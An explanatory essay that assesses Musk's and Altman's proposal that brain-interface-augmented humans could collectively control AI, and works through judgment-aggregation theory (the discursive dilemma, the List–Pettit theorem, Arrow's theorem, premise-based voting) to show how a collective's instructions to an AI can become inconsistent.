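# Can a population of augmented humans act as one agent that controls AI?

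## The proposal that augmented people could control AI together

A brain–computer interface carries signals from a person's brain to a computer, or from a computer to the brain. Companies test these devices mostly on people with paralysis or severe speech loss, but since 2016 Elon Musk has argued that they could also make artificial intelligence safe. In his view, if enough people connected their brains to AI systems, they would become part of the AI and decide together what it did, so it would no longer be a separate power that might turn on humanity.

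An augmented human is a person who thinks with the help of a brain interface, an AI system, or both. An AI extension is the AI system tied to one augmented human and meant to act on that person's will. The collective is all augmented humans. Musk proposes that the collective can control AI. This depends on turning billions of separate wills into something an AI can follow, and he has said very little about how that would happen.

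### What Musk, Altman and Merge Labs have said

The earliest of these statements comes from a podcast, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), in which Sam Altman asked Musk what a good future with AI would look like. Musk thought it very dangerous for one company or a few people to control advanced AI, partly because a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it. He said the technology therefore had to spread widely, which was why he, Altman and others had just founded the AI company OpenAI. He also thought people needed a much faster link between the brain and the "digital extension" they already have in their phones and computers. If anyone who wanted that link could have it, Musk said, this would also solve the control problem (the problem of keeping an AI more capable than people under human direction). Nobody would have to fear a dictator AI "because we are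 the AI, collectively". He offered this as a prediction, and as the best of the alternatives he could think of.

A year later, Musk described his new brain-implant company, Neuralink, to the blogger Tim Urban. In Urban's essay on the company, Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), Musk says that AI will vastly surpass human abilities, but that if it is linked to the will of many people, many people will want the outcome, "because it would be a function of their will". He pictures billions of human-AI pairs "who, collectively, make decisions about the future". He went further at a Neuralink demonstration in August 2020. According to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People Of Earth”*, he looked forward to a world controlled by "the combined will of the people of Earth".

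He has since weakened the claim slightly. In August 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Neuralink and the Future of Humanity*, he called the implant an idea that may help with AI safety and said he wouldn't want to present it as a panacea. But he still proposed to align AI with the "collective human will" by speeding up the output of human brains.

Altman proposed a looser version. *The Merge* (Altman, 2017) called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario", on the grounds that two species competing for dominance will end up in conflict. Altman wanted "one team" whose members all care about one another, and he counted both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot as mergers. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) proposes first solving alignment, which he defines as getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want over the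 long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available to harness "the collective will and wisdom of people". Musk, in 2016, had instead treated wide access and a fast link as themselves the solution to the control problem.

In January 2026 Altman's brain-interface company, Merge Labs, launched publicly with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents brain interfaces as a natural way for anyone to interact with AI. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, for which the founders talked to the journalist Ashlee Vance, the Caltech professor Mikhail Shapiro says he wants as many people as possible to be able to use the device. His co-founder Alex Blania considers it as important as human-level AI, because it would make that AI meaningful to people. These claims are about what a person might do or experience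 with an interface, and they include no plan for governing AI. Musk's recent emphasis has been similar. Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026) reports that he promised to ramp up production of implants in 2026 so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent AI. That is a more modest aim than controlling AI together, an idea that still rests mainly on what Musk said between 2016 and 2020.

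### What brain interfaces can do in late 2026

Today's hardware is nowhere near what the proposal needs. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed from the neck down, became the first person with a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, describes how a robot sewed electrode-laced threads into his motor cortex, and how he can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The people implanted since then are volunteers in clinical trials, and there are very few of them compared with the billions in Musk's forecast. In September 2026 Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page listed two active lines of work, one on controlling a computer or a robotic arm and one on decoding words. Both read from the brain. *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, by Myle, reports that the implant in the speech trial has produced audible words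 in the voice a patient had before falling ill. Writing to the brain is less advanced. Older devices stimulate nerves and brain areas to treat hearing loss and Parkinson's disease, but Neuralink's trial of an implant to restore sight was still only "upcoming", after a first test in a blind cat. Current implants also read from very little of the brain. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph has a reason to stress this because it is building a rival method, but today's implants do usually sit in a single area. None of these devices can read what a person thinks AI should be allowed to do. Merge Labs hopes to reach much more of the brain with ultrasound and signal-boosting proteins, which Blania expects to take many years.

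### The argument step by step

Musk's remarks fit together into something like this:

1. Each augmented human steers an AI extension, which does what that person wants.
2. Anyone who wants an AI extension can have one.
3. What all the AI extensions do adds up to the will of humanity.
4. Therefore AI is safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all three premises are true. It needs at least two more. One is that no powerful AI exists outside the extensions, or that the extensions could contain any that does. Musk recognized this when he told Urban that digital superintelligence should not get too far ahead of the merged interface. In 2017 he guessed that people without disabilities would be using one in eight to ten years, which means by 2027 at the latest. So far AI is ahead of the interface. By mid-2025 Altman was writing that AI agents were doing real cognitive work and that the takeoff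 had begun.

The other missing premise is that humanity's will is safe to carry out. Large majorities have wanted terrible things. Musk would probably repeat what he told Urban about democracy, borrowing from Churchill, that it is the worst system apart from all the others. That may be right, but it only supports the claim that joint human control is safer than control by a dictator, not that it is safe.

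The first of Musk's stated premises depends on his expectation that, with a fast enough link, the AI would feel like another layer of the person's own brain. OpenAI's announcement suggests a difficulty, because it says the new interfaces will benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals". If so, an AI system will work out what the person wants before any AI system acts on it.

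The second premise has drawn the most public criticism. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) argues that the technology billionaires will never let the masses merge with them. But Torres is guessing at motives, and is writing largely about uploading minds to computers, a more extreme idea than an implant. The cost is easier to estimate. Musk said in 2020 that he hoped to get the price of an implant down to a few thousand dollars, about what laser eye surgery costs. Core Memory reports that the Merge Labs approach would today require hundreds of thousands of dollars of gene therapy for one adult, and that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.

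Even if the price falls, some people will refuse the implant. Altman expects many to go on living much as they do now while "at least some" decide to plug in. When Fridman asked Musk whether hundreds of millions of people would have a Neuralink within a couple of decades, Musk said yes. That would still be a small minority of the world's population, and the proposal includes no explanation of how everyone else would have a say. Other people may be pressured into getting an implant. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who anticipate that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Musk described people who volunteer, and someone who gets an implant because they can't keep a job without one does not quite fit that description.

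### Separate control and joint control

The third premise has the most work to do, and it is where Musk runs two different arrangements together.

Under separate control, each person directs their own AI and no decision binds them all, much as drivers on a road each steer their own car. The phrase "anyone who wants it can have it" describes this arrangement. Under joint control, which "the combined will of the people of Earth" describes, many people's inputs go into one decision that directs AI. A ship is under joint control if its passengers vote on the destination and the helmsman obeys the vote.

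Urban argues in his essay that people will be safer when millions of them each hold a small share of the world's AI power, because many equal powers check one another and because AI will be "varied in its goals". Shortly afterwards, he quotes Musk on the billions who will make decisions collectively. But a single collective will that controlled the world would remove the variety that Urban relies on for safety. A supporter can defend either divided power or a collective will, but can't claim the safety of one and the unity of the other without explaining how they fit together.

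Separate control can produce results that none of the participants want, as when drivers who each steer as they please together create a traffic jam. It also leaves the most reckless person free to act, unless somebody else's AI can stop them in time. Joint control could forbid the reckless act, but it needs a way to reach decisions and a way to make every AI extension comply, including the extensions of people who voted against. An AI extension would then no longer simply do what its own person wants, so the first premise of the argument would need rewriting.

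Altman's 2025 essay comes closest to explaining how separate and joint control could fit together. He would give users a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". Each user would control AI separately, inside limits that people set jointly. This division is sensible and roughly how law works. He doesn't say how society should decide on the bounds, only that the world should start talking soon about them and about what "collective alignment" means.

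### A function, but which one?

Musk's phrase "a function of their will" sounds like an answer to that question. A small example shows why it isn't one.

Suppose three augmented humans, Ana, Ben and Carla, each answer yes or no to the proposition "AI systems should release an engineered microbe to clean the oceans." A function *f* combines their answers *a*, *b* and *c* into one answer, *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*). There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of answers, and *f* can return yes or no for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different functions. For ten people, the number of functions has 309 digits.

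The 256 include majority vote, where the answer that more than half the people give wins, as well as "do whatever Ana says" and "do the opposite of what most of them say". Each makes the outcome a function of the three people's will in the mathematical sense, but under the last one most of them never get what they want. So an outcome can be a function of people's will without a large number of people desiring it, contrary to what Musk told Urban.

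Even if Musk meant a *fair* function, he did not specify which one. Suppose that all three people's answers count equally, and that an extra yes can never turn the result from yes to no. Apart from the two functions that ignore the votes, three remain. The AI releases the microbe if at least one person says yes, if at least two do, or only if all three do. With a threshold of one, any single person can have the microbe released, much as they could under separate control. With a threshold of three, each person has a veto. For eight billion people, there are eight billion possible thresholds. Musk also spoke of the "sum" of many people's wills, which suggests counting votes, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

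An aggregation rule is a function that turns the members' judgments or preferences into one collective output. A decision procedure consists of the aggregation rule plus the rules for who may vote, on which questions and in what order. Even if Ana, Ben and Carla all agree on majority vote, the result could change if Carla is too young to vote, or if the person drafting the question writes "test" instead of "release".

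One vote on one proposition is also the easy case. People who steer AI would have to settle thousands of connected questions, and their answers would have to be consistent, meaning that all of them could hold at once. Someone who accepts "release the microbe" and also "AI systems must never release an engineered organism" is inconsistent, and no AI can carry out both instructions. Consistency also matters because an agent is something that has beliefs and goals and acts on them with reasonable consistency. Each person on a station platform is an agent, but the crowd they form is not. When Musk says that "we" will be the AI, he treats the collective as more like a person than a crowd.

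A defender of the proposal has to show that the augmented population would be one agent, rather than many agents with a voting system. This requires explaining whether the collective's judgments would be consistent if every individual's were. If they wouldn't be, the defender has to explain whether a better aggregation rule could fix this, and what people would give up by adopting it. It also matters whether the collective would want the same things next year, or even after being offered the same options in a different order.

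Other questions are about power. Someone has to choose the decision procedure before the collective exists to choose it, and members may then misreport their views to sway the result. Urban, who is sympathetic to the plan, worried that a hacker could change a person's vote through the implant without the person knowing. Some questions depend more on evidence than on argument: whether linked brains and larger groups judge better than individuals, whether people stay in charge of the AI systems they rely on, what has happened when large numbers of people steered one system together, and what people say they want from AI.

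## Why consistent members can form an inconsistent collective

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to tell an AI whether to deploy a new AI system that would run their city's power grid. They agree that the AI should deploy the system if and only if the system is both safe and beneficial. Ana thinks it is both, so she wants to deploy it. Ben thinks it is safe but not beneficial, and Carla thinks it is beneficial but not safe, so they both oppose deploying it.

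| | Safe? | Beneficial? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the three has made a mistake in reasoning. But if they vote on each question separately, a majority accepts that the system is safe, a majority accepts that it is beneficial, and a majority refuses to deploy it. Together these judgments contradict the test that all three endorse. The same thing happens if each name stands for a third of the world's population.

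An AI ordered to obey every majority judgment would have to regard the system as safe, regard it as beneficial, deploy any system that is both, and not deploy this one. It can't do all four. It also can't use the size of the majorities to decide which order to drop, because each of the three disputed judgments won by two to one. It could deploy the system and override the vote against deployment, or hold the system back as unsafe and override the vote on safety. Either way, the AI or whoever programmed it makes the choice instead of the voters. Consulting each vote only when its question comes up doesn't solve the problem. The AI might then dismiss the engineers who stand by in case the system fails, because the collective has judged the system safe, while still refusing to switch it on.

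Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma: majorities of consistent people accept a set of propositions that contradict one another.

### From contract law to groups in general

The modern discussion began in 1986, when the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager looked at how a panel of judges reaches a verdict that depends on several findings. In the standard example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges split exactly as Ana, Ben and Carla do. The defendant is not liable if the judges vote only on liability, but is liable if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results. Lawyers came to call this the doctrinal paradox. List (2009) notes in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that an author named Vacca had published a similar example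 in 1921.

For Kornhauser and Sager, the puzzle was which of the two voting methods a court should use. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that the problem could arise in any group that bases its decisions on reasons. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each of three workers doubts a different one of these conditions, each condition has majority support, yet all three workers vote against the sacrifice. The group's judgments can therefore contradict each other even when its members agree unanimously on the conclusion.

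The votes can also take place on different days. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote by majority in January to promise tax cuts and in June to promise more defense spending. In September they have to decide whether to cut other spending, and a majority may not vote the way the two earlier promises require. A collective that steered AI would build up a much longer record of such votes. A new vote could be consistent with each earlier vote and still contradict two of them combined.

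### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule, whether majority vote or any other, can avoid this problem while meeting four conditions.

They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least these propositions: *P*, *Q*, "*P* and *Q*", and "not both *P* and *Q*". In the deploy example, *P* is "the system is safe" and *Q* is "the system is beneficial". Because everyone accepts the test, "*P* and *Q*" amounts to "deploy", and "not both *P* and *Q*" amounts to "don't deploy".

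Universal domain requires the rule to work for every profile, meaning every possible combination of the members' views, as long as each member is rational in three ways. A member's judgments must be complete (for each proposition, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept).

Anonymity is the condition that the members count equally. If Ana and Ben swapped all their views, the collective result would stay the same.

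Systematicity requires the collective judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the members who accept "safe" are exactly those who accept "beneficial", the collective must accept both or neither.

Finally, the output must meet the standard already set for each member. The collective's judgments must be complete, consistent and deductively closed.

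Majority vote in a group with an odd number of members satisfies the first three conditions, and fails only on the last. The theorem is that every rule fails on at least one. The proof is short:

1. Under anonymity and systematicity together, only the number of supporters can matter. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the collective must accept both or neither.
2. In the deploy example, "safe", "beneficial" and "don't deploy" have two supporters each. So the collective must accept all three or none of them.
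3. Suppose it accepts all three. "Deploy" follows from "safe" and "beneficial", so the collective must accept "deploy" as well as "don't deploy", and is inconsistent.
4. Suppose it accepts none of them. Since it doesn't accept "don't deploy", completeness requires it to accept "deploy". But "safe" follows from "deploy", and the collective doesn't accept "safe". It has again broken a condition.
5. For a larger group with an odd number of members, add people in pairs. One member of each pair agrees with Ana on everything, and the other thinks the system neither safe nor beneficial. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions in step 2, so the numbers stay equal and the same argument applies.
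6. For an even number of members, take a profile in which half accept "deploy" and half accept "don't deploy". The collective must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

Step 5 works at any scale. A population of 8,000,000,001 would consist of Ana, Ben, Carla and 3,999,999,999 such pairs, and "safe", "beneficial" and "don't deploy" would each have 4,000,000,001 supporters.

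The proof also doesn't depend on what threshold the group uses for acceptance. Suppose every proposition, including "don't deploy", needs unanimous support. Then Ana, Ben and Carla accept nothing as a group, and the AI gets no instruction.

Universal domain and anonymity are hard to object to, but List and Pettit concede that systematicity is more controversial. A group could drop it and settle "deploy" differently from the reasons for deploying, though that creates other problems. Other researchers have since weakened the conditions. According to List's review, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees dropped anonymity, kept the other conditions, and found that only dictatorships satisfied them. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's judgments always become the collective's. Later results let the collective use different standards for different propositions, as long as it settles each one by the votes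 on that proposition alone and accepts whatever everyone accepts. When the propositions have denser logical connections than those in the deploy example, only dictatorships meet these conditions too.

### Why three connected propositions are enough

Not every contradiction can arise in this way. "Release the microbe" and "AI systems must never release an engineered organism" contradict each other, but consistent people who decide by majority will never accept both. Each majority would contain more than half of the members, so at least one person would have to accept both statements and would therefore be inconsistent.

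Three majorities can have no member in common. Ana and Ben accept that the system is safe, Ana and Carla accept that it is beneficial, and Ben and Carla reject deployment. Any two of these majorities share a member, but nobody belongs to all three, so the collective holds a combination of views that none of its members holds.

According to List's review, majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the questions include three or more propositions that can't all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. "Safe", "beneficial" and "don't deploy" are such a set under the agreed test. A group can avoid these sets by voting only on unconnected questions, or on questions that conflict only in pairs. But any decision that rests on two separate reasons involves such a set, and it is hard to think of an important decision about AI that doesn't rest on at least two.

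### Estimates instead of yes and no

People who steer AI would also have to agree on quantities, such as how much electricity it may use or how much risk it may take. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) shows that the same difficulty arises here, even though numbers seem to leave more room for compromise because a group can settle on a value in the middle.

In one example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and gross domestic product (GDP). All three accept that GDP equals output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and each expert's estimates fit this equation.

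| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

The median is the middle value when the estimates are sorted by size. The median output per worker multiplied by the median number of workers gives 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. An AI that based a budget on the median GDP would count on 144 billion euros more than the panel's other two medians imply. Averages have the same problem. The average output per worker, 103 thousand euros, multiplied by the average number of workers, 30 million, gives 3,090 billion, but the average estimate of GDP is 3,016 billion.

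Dietrich and List call a problem "non-simple" if three or more variables can take values that are inconsistent together, although any smaller subset of those values is consistent. The three medians are such values, since any two of them could be right together, but not all three. The deploy example is also non-simple, with yes and no as the only values.

They then set out six conditions for a good aggregation rule. The table also shows which of these the median and the average meet when a group applies them to each variable separately. (For the median, the number of members must be odd.)

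| Condition | What it requires | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of consistent individual estimates. | yes | yes |
| Collective rationality | The collective estimates are consistent. | no | no |
| Anonymity | The result doesn't depend on which member holds which views. | yes | yes |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the group splits into two camps over two sets of estimates, the camp that wins would also win if the camps exchanged their sets. | yes | yes |
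| Issuewise independence | The collective estimate of a variable depends only on the members' estimates of that variable. | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the collective's own estimates, these stay the same. | yes | no |

The average fails the last condition because any change in one person's estimate shifts it. If two people estimate 10 and 20, the average is 15. If the first person is persuaded by that result and switches to 15, the average rises to 17.5.

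Dietrich and List prove in Theorem 1 that no rule meets all six conditions for any non-simple problem. Earlier theorems about many-valued judgments applied only when the variables were connected in highly structured ways. This one covers a wide class of realistic cases, including many in which one quantity depends on two or more others. It also applies when people disagree about how the quantities are connected, because the model can treat the connection as one more thing to judge. Ana, Ben and Carla accepted the same test for deployment, but a real population would include people who thought safety alone was enough to justify deploying an AI system, and a rule would have to combine people's views on the test as well.

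The authors consider the first four conditions in the table hard to give up and the last two easier to question. They ask, for example, why a group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. Their main reason for keeping the last two is that a rule without them lets some members move the result their way by misreporting their views.

### Arrow's theorem as a result about judgments

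These theorems follow an earlier one from 1951, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules for combining members' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required a rule to accept any set of individual rankings and to respect unanimous preferences. The collective ranking of two options could depend only on how the members ranked those two, and no one person's preferences could always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meeting these conditions always produces a coherent ranking.

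List's review explains how to restate preferences as judgments. Someone who ranks *x* above *y* above *z* accepts the propositions "*x* is preferable to *y*", "*y* is preferable to *z*" and "*x* is preferable to *z*". A collective that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* accepts three propositions that can't all be true, although any two of them can. So a cycle of majority preferences, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century, is a special case of the discursive dilemma.

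The translation doesn't work as well in the other direction, as List and Pettit (2004) explain in a companion paper also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Ben's judgments show which package of views he accepts, but not whether he would rather the group adopted Ana's package or Carla's, and a ranking would need that information. The two theorems' conditions also differ. Anonymity is stronger than the absence of a dictator, and systematicity is stronger than Arrow's requirement about pairs of options. List and Pettit therefore conclude that neither theorem is a straightforward corollary of the other. A defender of the collective has to deal with both, since an agent needs coherent beliefs as well as coherent goals.

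### What intelligence and faster links would change

List and Pettit's theorem assumes members who never contradict themselves and who accept every consequence of what they believe. List and Pettit admit that few real people are like this, but point out that the assumption strengthens their result, because a rule that can't reliably combine the views of perfectly consistent people won't do better with inconsistent ones. Musk might reply that augmented humans will reason better than ordinary voters, but an AI extension that removed every contradiction from its user's thinking would produce the kind of member the theorem already assumes.

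A faster link doesn't help either. If Ana's vote arrived in a millisecond instead of a week, the bottom row of the table would be the same. An interface might also carry more than a yes or a no, such as how confident she is or how strongly she approves. Dietrich and List's model covers this too, because its values can be degrees of belief or approval.

Intelligence could change the views themselves. If better-informed people agreed more often, the profiles that cause inconsistency might become rare. This seems plausible for some factual questions, such as whether a power grid controller will fail in a heat wave, but less so for what counts as a benefit, which intelligent people have long disagreed about. In the extreme case, a link might be so close that everyone made the same judgments, leaving nothing to combine. But Musk spoke of billions of human-AI pairs and the will of many people,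 which implies that individuals would still have minds of their own.

### How often the contradiction would arise

An impossibility theorem shows that some profile of views will cause problems, but not how common such profiles are. A collective that never encountered one could keep voting without difficulty. Such theorems also don't show that groups can't decide anything. In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik (2016) instead interprets these results as showing that groups have too many usable rules, which may give different answers, and that none of them is ideal.

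*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) gives the most useful estimates of how often majorities contradict one another in decisions structured like the deploy example. Each member can hold one of four consistent views: the system is both safe and beneficial, only safe, only beneficial, or neither. Three members can therefore hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of views. The majorities contradict one another in only six of these, which are the six ways of giving Ana's, Ben's and Carla's views to three people. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four views and the members judge independently, the chance of a contradiction is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

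The chance that majorities accept both "safe" and "beneficial" but reject deployment is about 22% for 11 members and about 25% for large groups. In a large group, each claim wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both claims, so a majority for deployment almost never forms.

The equal split is a special case, however, and small departures from it matter a great deal:

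| Chance that a member accepts both / only safe / only beneficial / neither | 3 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 9.8% | 34% | 61% |
| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 9.7% | 24% | 17% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 12% | 58% | 78% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12% | 42% | 22% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 22% | 99.9% | about 100% |

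As a group grows, the share of members who accept each claim gets closer to the probability that any one member accepts it. If each member has a more than 50% chance of accepting "safe" and a more than 50% chance of accepting "beneficial", but a less than 50% chance of accepting both, the chance of a contradiction approaches 100%. If any of these three probabilities is clearly on the other side of 50%, the chance of a contradiction approaches zero. With billions of independent voters, it would be practically 100% or zero. A larger population therefore doesn't prevent contradictions by itself, and the difference between the fourth and fifth rows shows that a shift of two percentage points is enough to reverse the outcome.

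List also considers the case where the questions have correct answers and people are fairly good at finding them. Suppose the system is safe and beneficial, and each person has a 60% chance of being right on each point, independently. Then only 36% of people will be right on both. A very large population will almost certainly judge correctly that the system is safe and that it is beneficial, yet wrongly refuse to deploy it. To avoid this contradiction, each person must be right on each point more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half). With ten reasons instead of two, the figure is about 93%, and with a hundred it is above 99%. The best argument that intelligence would help is that sufficiently reliable people would avoid the contradiction, but the reliability they need rises with the number of reasons. If at least one of the reasons is false, and people are still right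 more often than not on each, the risk of contradiction disappears as the group grows.

Dietrich and List have a more optimistic result, in which the risk of inconsistency under the median rule vanishes as the group grows. This doesn't contradict List's figures, because Dietrich and List assume that people are more likely than not to be right on every question, including the conclusion. The people in List's figures, who have a 60% chance of being right about each reason, don't meet that requirement. Dietrich and List call their assumptions very unrealistic.

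The most important assumption in List's calculation is that a person's judgment on one reason is independent of their judgment on the other. People who trust the makers of an AI system will probably think it both safe and beneficial, and people who distrust them will probably think it neither. The contradiction becomes rarer as the two judgments become more correlated, and it never occurs if they always match. List still concludes in the published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), that the paradox is "likely to occur under plausible conditions".

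Records of real votes on connected questions are scarce. Slavkovik suggests that people outside the courts mostly avoid such votes and prefer to talk until they agree. List cites a study of three environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Voters accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of those in the sample had voted for that combination. A large electorate can therefore adopt a package that hardly anyone in it supports, though this case isn't quite a discursive dilemma because nobody held a separate vote on the combination.

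The best count is in Hitt's *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), which searched US Supreme Court decisions from 1946 to 2010 for cases in which a majority backed the judgment but a majority also rejected each reason for it. A well-known example is *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), about whether a company from the District of Columbia could sue a Virginia company in federal court. There were two possible grounds for allowing the suit. Two of the nine justices accepted the first and three accepted the second, so the District company won by five votes to four, even though seven justices had rejected the first ground and six the second.

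Hitt used signs of a divided court to pick out likely cases, and law students checked them by reading the opinions. They found 146 paradoxes, about 2% of the 7,417 precedents in the analysis. The real number may be higher, since the students read only the cases that showed those signs. Paradoxes were much more common where the stakes were high, making up about 11% of the decisions that exercised judicial review over Congress, compared with about 1.5% of other decisions. In a later book, *Inconsistency and Indecision in the United States Supreme Court*, Hitt finds that such judgments became rarer over time, as the Court took fewer cases and left more disputes unresolved.

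We can't assume the 2% rate holds for billions of people, because the Court consists of nine lawyers with similar training and hears unusually hard cases. If it did hold, a collective that settled 10,000 connected questions about AI would contradict itself about 200 times. Hitt's study also found that federal judges at every level followed the paradoxical precedents less often than comparable ones, because it was unclear which line of reasoning to apply. An AI given similarly inconsistent instructions would also have to choose which reasoning to follow.

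## Voting rules that restore consistency and what they give up

Ana thinks the new power grid system is both safe and beneficial, Ben thinks it is only safe and Carla thinks it is only beneficial. Their majority votes contradict one another, but they can still give their AI consistent instructions. Several other rules avoid the contradiction by dropping one or more of List and Pettit's conditions, but they lead to different decisions. (A dash means that the group makes no judgment.)

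| Rule | Condition it drops | Safe? | Beneficial? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | systematicity | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | systematicity, completeness | – | – | no |
| Sequential | systematicity | depends on order | depends on order | depends on order |
| Distance-based | systematicity | tie | tie | tie |
| Supermajority above two-thirds | completeness | – | – | – |
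| Ben decides alone | anonymity | yes | no | no |

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A group that uses a premise-based rule votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them. Ana, Ben and Carla would judge the system safe and beneficial, each by two votes to one, so the AI would deploy it even though two of the three oppose deployment. This rule gives up systematicity, because the collective judgment on deployment depends on the members' votes about safety and benefit, not on their views about deployment. In return, the group gets shared reasons that the AI can use in later decisions. If the AI has to decide whether to keep engineers on standby, it can rely on the collective judgment that the system is safe.

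A group that uses a conclusion-based rule votes only on the conclusion. Deployment then loses two to one. The AI has a clear instruction, but no collective reasons to apply to the next case. Ben would change his mind if the system were more useful, and Carla would if it were safer, but the engineers can't learn this from the vote.

Leaving out the reasons can also be an advantage. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List 2006) gives the example of a law to protect a natural habitat. Religious and atheist legislators may all support the law, but declaring the habitat God's creation would put some of them off. People may likewise agree to forbid an AI from doing something even if they will never agree on why.

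The choice between the two rules has mattered in practice. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly had to decide whether the new parliament should have two chambers. As List explains in *Collective Wisdom*, drawing on the political theorist Jon Elster, the members fell into three groups of roughly equal size. The moderates wanted a stable regime and thought two chambers would provide it. The radicals also wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. The reactionaries thought two chambers would bring stability, which they didn't want. The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected a second chamber. If members had instead voted honestly on whether stability was desirable and whether two chambers would bring it, both would have won a majority, and the Assembly would have created a second chamber.

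On factual questions, either rule can be more accurate. In the large population where each member is right 60% of the time about each reason, most people vote against deploying a safe and beneficial system, and a premise-based rule would correct that mistake. But List also describes experts who can tell that a space shuttle is unsafe without knowing which part is faulty. Suppose a grid system has five components, and 60% of people correctly judge that one is defective but divide evenly over which one. Only 12% blame any given component and 88% clear it, so a premise-based vote declares the whole system safe. The more accurate rule is the one based on the questions people are more likely to answer correctly, and a population may not know in advance which those are.

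### How a group can do what every member opposes

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) examines a more serious drawback of premise-based voting. Suppose the system must also be affordable before the AI may deploy it. Ana thinks it isn't, while Ben and Carla think it is. Their other views about the system stay the same.

| | Safe? | Beneficial? | Affordable? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
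| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Carla | no | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based result | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the AI deploys a system that all three members want it to leave switched off. This violates the Pareto principle that a group shouldn't choose an outcome if every member prefers another. Musk expected people to want an outcome that was a function of their will, but none of these members wants this one, even though the function is reasonable and treats them all equally.

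The reverse can happen when any single reason is enough. In List's habitat example, three legislators each favor protection for a different reason. Each reason loses two to one, so a premise-based rule leaves the habitat unprotected, although all three voted to protect it.

A higher voting threshold can sometimes prevent the AI from deploying against unanimous opposition. If deployment requires all of *K* conditions, the group can count a condition as met only if more than 1 − 1/*K* of its members accept it. With three conditions, the threshold is more than two-thirds, so fewer than a third of the members reject each condition that passes. If all three pass, at least one member must accept all of them and therefore support deployment. However, the threshold rises with each added condition.

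This solution fails for slightly more complicated tests. Suppose the AI should deploy any system that meets at least three of four criteria. Ana thinks a system meets only the first and second, Ben only the second and third, and Carla only the first and third. They all oppose deployment, but three criteria have majority support, so the AI deploys it. Requiring more than two-thirds support for each criterion would prevent this but cause the opposite mistake. In a larger group, everyone might think the system meets the first two criteria, while half also think it meets the third and the other half think it meets the fourth. They would all want to deploy it, but only two criteria would pass. Nehring proves that when a test has four or more criteria, and a system must meet more than one but not all of them, any rule that settles each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous view, unless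 one member dictates the result.

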